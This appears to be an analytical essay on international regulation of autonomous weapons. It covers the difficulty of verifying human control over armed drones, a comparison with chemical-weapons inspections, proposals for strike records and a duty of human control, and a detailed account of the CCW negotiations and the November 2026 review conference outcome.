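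Support for a protocol is broad. Forty-four states, including France, Germany and Pakistan, signed a joint *Working paper* (2025) on the Group's work, presented by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. Before the review conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority at first backed a binding protocol by 2028. In September, China said only that it supported developing rules within the CCW. Russia and the United States resisted, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, leaving its legal status open.

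### Two drones from the same factory

Even the December 2025 draft does not provide for inspectors or require states to declare weapons to an outside body. States would investigate incidents themselves and could choose to exchange information about their weapons reviews. Stricter verification faces a technical problem.

Suppose two drones come off the same production line with the same camera, computer, radio, warhead and program for recognising tanks. The only difference between them may be a single software setting that makes one send a picture to an operator and wait for approval when it finds a tank, while the other attacks at once.

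An inspector cannot tell by taking a drone apart whether it needs an operator's approval to strike. The radio shows that an operator could approve a strike, but not that the drone has to wait for approval. A demonstration would not prove this either, because the army could switch on the approval step just for the visit. The inspector could ask to read the software, but that would reveal how the drone recognises targets and copes with jamming, which an enemy could use to fool it. Even then, the inspector would need proof that every drone in the fleet runs the same version, and the army could install a different version the next day.

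Engineers could build the restriction into the hardware, so that the warhead arms only after a coded signal from the control station. Inspectors could examine this lock, but they would also have to check whether a person sends the signal, since a computer at the control station could approve every request within a millisecond.

A ban on all armed drones, which Altmann recommended in 2013, would largely avoid the verification problem because inspectors can see and count armed drones. But governments are even less likely to accept it, now that such drones are common on the battlefield. A narrow ban on autonomy might attract more states, but it would be very hard to verify.

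### The comparison with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed inspection system of any treaty that bans a whole class of weapons. Each state that joins must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check the declarations, take samples and watch the weapons being destroyed. In July 2023 they confirmed that the last declared stockpile, the American one, had been destroyed. They also inspect civilian chemical plants. If a state suspects another of cheating, it can demand an inspection at short notice, which the organisation's executive council can stop only by a three-quarters majority.

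Dual use alone is no reason to give up on arms control. GIGA (2026), the research institute in Hamburg, argues that traditional arms control is obsolete for autonomous weapons because they grow out of civilian AI. But many chemical weapons grow out of civilian chemistry too. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water and has also killed soldiers in trenches. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose.

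Chemical weapons leave more physical evidence than autonomous ones. Inspectors can't see a state's purpose in either case, but a state that wants to gas an army needs tonnes of the agent, along with reactors and filled shells, so inspectors can weigh stocks and find residues. An army that wants a thousand drones to strike without approval needs no extra material, only a copy of a file. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention are also far from being able to check software. During an inspection on demand, the host state may protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off its computers, but inspectors of autonomous weapons would need to see what is on those computers.

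Chemical inspections have limits too. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and investigators later attributed sarin and chlorine attacks to its air force. No state demanded a short-notice inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A treaty can be worth having even if it doesn't catch every violation, but inspectors relied on physical evidence to find the gaps in Syria's declaration.

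In the introduction to *Making Treaties Work* (2007), Ulfstein, Marauhn and Zimmermann call information about the relevant facts, such as the manufacture and storage of weapons, a fundamental requirement for assessing compliance. They warn that one state's breach can lead others to abandon their own obligations, because they will not tolerate free-riders. The mere possibility of cheating may even prevent states from concluding a treaty. The book does not discuss autonomous weapons, but the same reasoning applies to them. A general who expects the enemy to jam every radio link will hesitate to give up drones that work without one, unless there is some way of knowing whether the enemy has given them up too.

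According to the same introduction, the law of treaties allows a state in some cases to suspend a treaty after another party's serious breach, but not to suspend provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. Applied to the draft protocol, this suggests that states would have to keep limiting their own attacks to protect civilians even if an enemy cheated, which makes verification less decisive for those limits. Verification is most necessary for the promise not to make or stockpile certain weapons, because that promise is closer to ordinary arms control, where each state's restraint depends more on that of others.

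Jutta Brunnée's chapter on compliance control in the same book discusses a gentler approach. Abram and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states break treaties more often because the rules are unclear or their capacities are limited than because they mean to cheat. If so, the remedy is openness, technical help and constant argument. Unclear rules are a problem for human control, and regular meetings at which armies explain how they limit their weapons might help, but they would not reassure a government that suspects deliberate cheating.

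### Proving human control after the attack

In a 2018 working paper for ICRAC, Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud call it "virtually impossible" for inspectors to verify that a weapon has no autonomous option, and they expect states to find such verification far too intrusive. They propose checking attacks instead, with a tamper-proof system that can show afterwards whether a human directly controlled a given strike.

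The drone and the control station would record what the operator saw and ordered, and when. The army would keep the record secret, but compute a short digital fingerprint from it and send that to an international body. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the fingerprint, and changing even one character of the record produces a different fingerprint. If someone later questioned the strike, the army would hand over the record and the international body would compute the fingerprint again. A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the army sent the fingerprint.

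This is a clever answer to the secrecy problem, because the army reveals details only about disputed attacks, perhaps months later. It would also help courts, which otherwise depend on the memory and goodwill of the people they are investigating.

But a fingerprint cannot show that the original record was true. The army could let a machine choose the target and generate a false approval in the operator's name. It could also leave an attack out of the system, and someone would then first have to prove whose drone it was. Even a genuine approval may mean very little if the operator had two seconds to look at a blurred picture. The record would at least expose that, if the treaty defined how much time and information an operator needs.

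The most serious gap in Altmann's scheme is that it cannot reveal a state that obeys the rules in peacetime but plans to switch its whole fleet to autonomous attack on the first day of a war, because secure records provide evidence only about attacks. Altmann has long worried about arms races and rapid escalation between such fleets, and his scheme gives rivals little reassurance on that point before fighting starts.

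Records could also be used to check compliance with a rule that applies to the launch. The army would document the search area, the time limit, the permitted targets and what the commander knew about civilians nearby. This would not require a constant radio link and would fit Marauhn's account of responsibility, although he has not proposed it. It would not satisfy Altmann and Gubrud, who want evidence of direct human control over the attack itself.

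### Requiring control instead of banning a category

Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, argued for a ban in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016). Four years later, in *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots*, he and Elvira Rosert argued that campaigners had copied the successful campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers too closely. Those campaigns could demand that states get rid of a specific object, but a ban on a category of autonomous weapons invites endless argument about what belongs in it. They recommended a positive duty to keep the use of force under human control. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer also favours a legally binding obligation of this kind and explains why it is so hard to agree on in the CCW.

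The two drones show the advantage of a duty of control over a ban on a category of weapons. Under a ban, lawyers would have to decide whether the drone that waits for approval is also an autonomous weapon, since it could become one within seconds. A duty of control would let the army keep both drones, and the army would break the rule if it let either attack without the required control. A state could accept this duty without scrapping its fleet, and the duty would still apply to weapons not yet designed.

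Rosert and Sauer's approach gives outsiders more to examine than the weapon alone, such as doctrine, training, staffing and the records of attacks. If one operator is responsible for 500 drones that attack at the same time, an inspector can tell without the source code that the operator cannot judge each strike. The approach still requires a definition of control, so Marauhn's doubts about the phrase apply here too, and it does not let outsiders see the software.

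Arms control lawyers have begun to treat command and control as part of their field. Myjer and Marauhn's *Research Handbook on International Arms Control Law* (2022) includes a chapter on it by Barry de Vries and Rafael Lima Asche. Robert Frau wrote the chapter on autonomous weapons, so its conclusions should not be credited to Marauhn. But the choice of topics fits Marauhn's own emphasis on command and control in 2014.

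## How the consensus rule shaped the Geneva talks up to November 2026

States can turn any of these rules into a CCW protocol only if none of the convention's 128 members objects. When the chair of a meeting proposes a decision, a single objection blocks it, however many members are in favour. A government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. The rule applies to the agenda, an expert group's mandate, its report and finally the protocol itself.

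A member can let a protocol pass without joining it. The protocol banning blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). A government could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and go on building them. Some governments block such a protocol anyway, probably because allies, courts and voters would judge even the armies of states that stayed out by the new standard.

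### The mandates from 2016 to 2026

The informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 gave opponents little to veto, since nobody was negotiating a text. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (United Nations, *Final report*, 2025), whose first task was to explore options. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument in 2018, but the mandate members agreed on in 2019 referred only to a "normative and operational framework", which could mean a treaty, a code of conduct or very little new. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, most governments wanted binding rules but Russia, India and the United States did not, and the Group got another year to consider "possible measures".

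A single state can also disrupt a session before it starts. In March 2022, two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the Group's agenda, so the delegates could only talk informally.

The 2023 mandate came closer to a treaty. Under it, the Group was to produce "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last four words made the mandate acceptable both to governments that wanted a protocol and to those that wanted to prevent one. The Group had ten days a year and was to finish preferably by the end of 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). It also had to adopt its report by consensus.

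From 2024 the Dutch chair circulated a "rolling text" and revised it after hearing objections. This method shows early on what nobody will accept, but it also rewards states for objecting, because the chair has to move towards whoever is least satisfied. Support for the text still grew. In September 2025 Brazil told the Group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 countries that took that view. The annual meeting of CCW members in November 2025 did not take the matter further. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and delegates skipped the general debate.

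On the last day of the September 2026 session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition still made an agreement doubtful. The Group did agree overnight, and the Dutch government called the result a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). The ICRC was less impressed, and 日本時事新聞 reports that it pointed out that the Group had only restated general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. A ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had broad support but did not get into the text.

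The agreed elements also exclude a weapon if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and time. They therefore leave out a missile fired at a particular building but should still cover the Harpy.

### Why some states resist binding rules

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, summarised by 日本時事新聞, the United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

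The point about speed has some force, because ratification takes years and an army can update software overnight. But a limit on how long or over what area a weapon may search does not become obsolete when the software changes.

Russia objects to new restrictions of any kind. Israel has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. India has called a binding instrument premature. China's position has been less clear, and it abstained when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations in October 2026.

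Some governments have doubts about binding rules but do not oppose limits in principle. Japan told the United Nations in May 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that work without any human involvement. It wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, and thought all countries with advanced technology had to take part.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Members had three main proposals for the Group's next mandate. One was in the American paper. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, drafted another (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Brazil and five other states made the most ambitious proposal (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). These seven wanted to settle the open questions in negotiations instead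 of holding another round of discussion.

| Mandate | What the Group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| The seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Adopted in November 2026 | An instrument of undecided legal nature | 2028 | 10 days a year |

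The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November with a dispute over who could speak. CCW meetings have long let observers such as the European Union speak. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object, and *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported that the dispute disrupted the first day. Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They had to cancel some formal meetings and did much of the bargaining in private.

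Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted the states that supported a binding treaty and published the result in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Campaigners have an interest in a high number, but press reports gave similar figures. Farge (2026) reported around 100 countries in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, and Ziegler (2026) reported nearly 100 in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, though the journalists may have relied on the same count. If all 98 were CCW members, they made up more than three quarters of the membership and exceeded the 86 votes needed under a two-thirds rule.

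Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, describes how the text changed in the last two days. By Thursday evening the main parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that somebody disputes. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new version proposed a "framework protocol". The convention is already a framework, and hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol under it would be.

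During the night the supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. They accepted a protocol in place of the framework protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, without the presumption that it would be a protocol. At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen still required the Group to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". According to talk in the corridors, its head had said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three the draft no longer contained either expression.

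The talks ended after four o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, so some earlier reports are out of date. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), for example, came out on Friday afternoon, about twelve hours before they ended.

Under the adopted decision, the Group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". 日本時事新聞 describes the terms, based on the version of the final document that the UN's disarmament office marked as adopted. The Group is to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice, and to consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Its report, due in 2028, is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The Group must also adopt this report by consensus, so any member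 can still block a recommendation for a protocol.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. This seems a little too strong for the United States, which had asked for a document guaranteed to be non-binding and a mandate running until 2031. It got the ten days a year it wanted, but a binding protocol remains possible and the deadline is Schialer's. The Group has also moved from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, which is slow progress for a body that has discussed the subject since 2017.

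### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The main argument for staying in the Geneva talks is that the states most likely to build autonomous weapons take part in them. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban on blinding lasers, which shows what their participation can achieve. 日本時事新聞 points out that without such states, Japan could be bound by a protocol that did not cover the weapons of North Korea, Russia and China.

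Russia and the United States took part in the talks, but they used their participation to remove rules and could still decline to join whatever protocol remained. CCW members last agreed on a new protocol in 2003. Belgium warned in October 2026 that failing to agree on a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the convention. According to Farge, some observers and former military officials now think states should be prepared to consider a process outside the convention.

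States have twice before avoided the CCW's consensus rule by negotiating a treaty elsewhere. In 1996 CCW members tightened the rules on landmines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing governments to write a ban, and they negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. They signed it in December 1997, fourteen months after the invitation. In 2006 a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway started a separate process, and governments adopted a convention in Dublin in May 2008.

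The landmine treaty now has about 160 members and the cluster munitions convention about 110. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty. Russia and Ukraine have fired cluster munitions in their war, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine since 2023.

Recent withdrawals from weapons treaties are a more serious warning. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention. Marauhn and his co-editors warned about free-riding by parties that break a treaty, but the withdrawals suggest that a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty can have the same effect. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be at least as vulnerable.

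A treaty outside the CCW therefore looks more promising for regulating how the weapons are used than for banning their possession. A state can follow rules on use whatever its enemy does.

The UN General Assembly offers a middle route between the CCW and talks among willing states only, since all UN members can take part and a majority can decide. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, but the Assembly adopted the same treaty days later by 154 votes to 3. China joined it in 2020, so a treaty adopted by vote can still attract a major military power. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which was negotiated under an Assembly mandate.

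The Assembly has so far not started negotiations on autonomous weapons. It passed its first resolution on them in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and held informal consultations in New York in May 2025. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, which had supported the first resolution, voted against this one, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

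The resolution asked the CCW to do the work and did not specify the legal form of the instrument, so the 163 votes are not evidence of support for leaving the CCW, or even for a binding treaty. The 98 states counted in Geneva better indicate how many might take part in treaty negotiations elsewhere, though some would surely hesitate to go ahead without the major powers.

States can negotiate a treaty outside the consensus rule and still remain in the CCW. Governments that had joined the cluster munitions convention stayed in the CCW's talks on a weaker protocol, which the United States supported and which would have let armies keep many newer munitions. About 50 states blocked it in 2011, so the consensus rule for once protected the stricter standard. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise block a weak text in 2028. The Group begins work on the text on 1 March 2027, and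 its mandate does not prevent willing states from negotiating elsewhere in the meantime.
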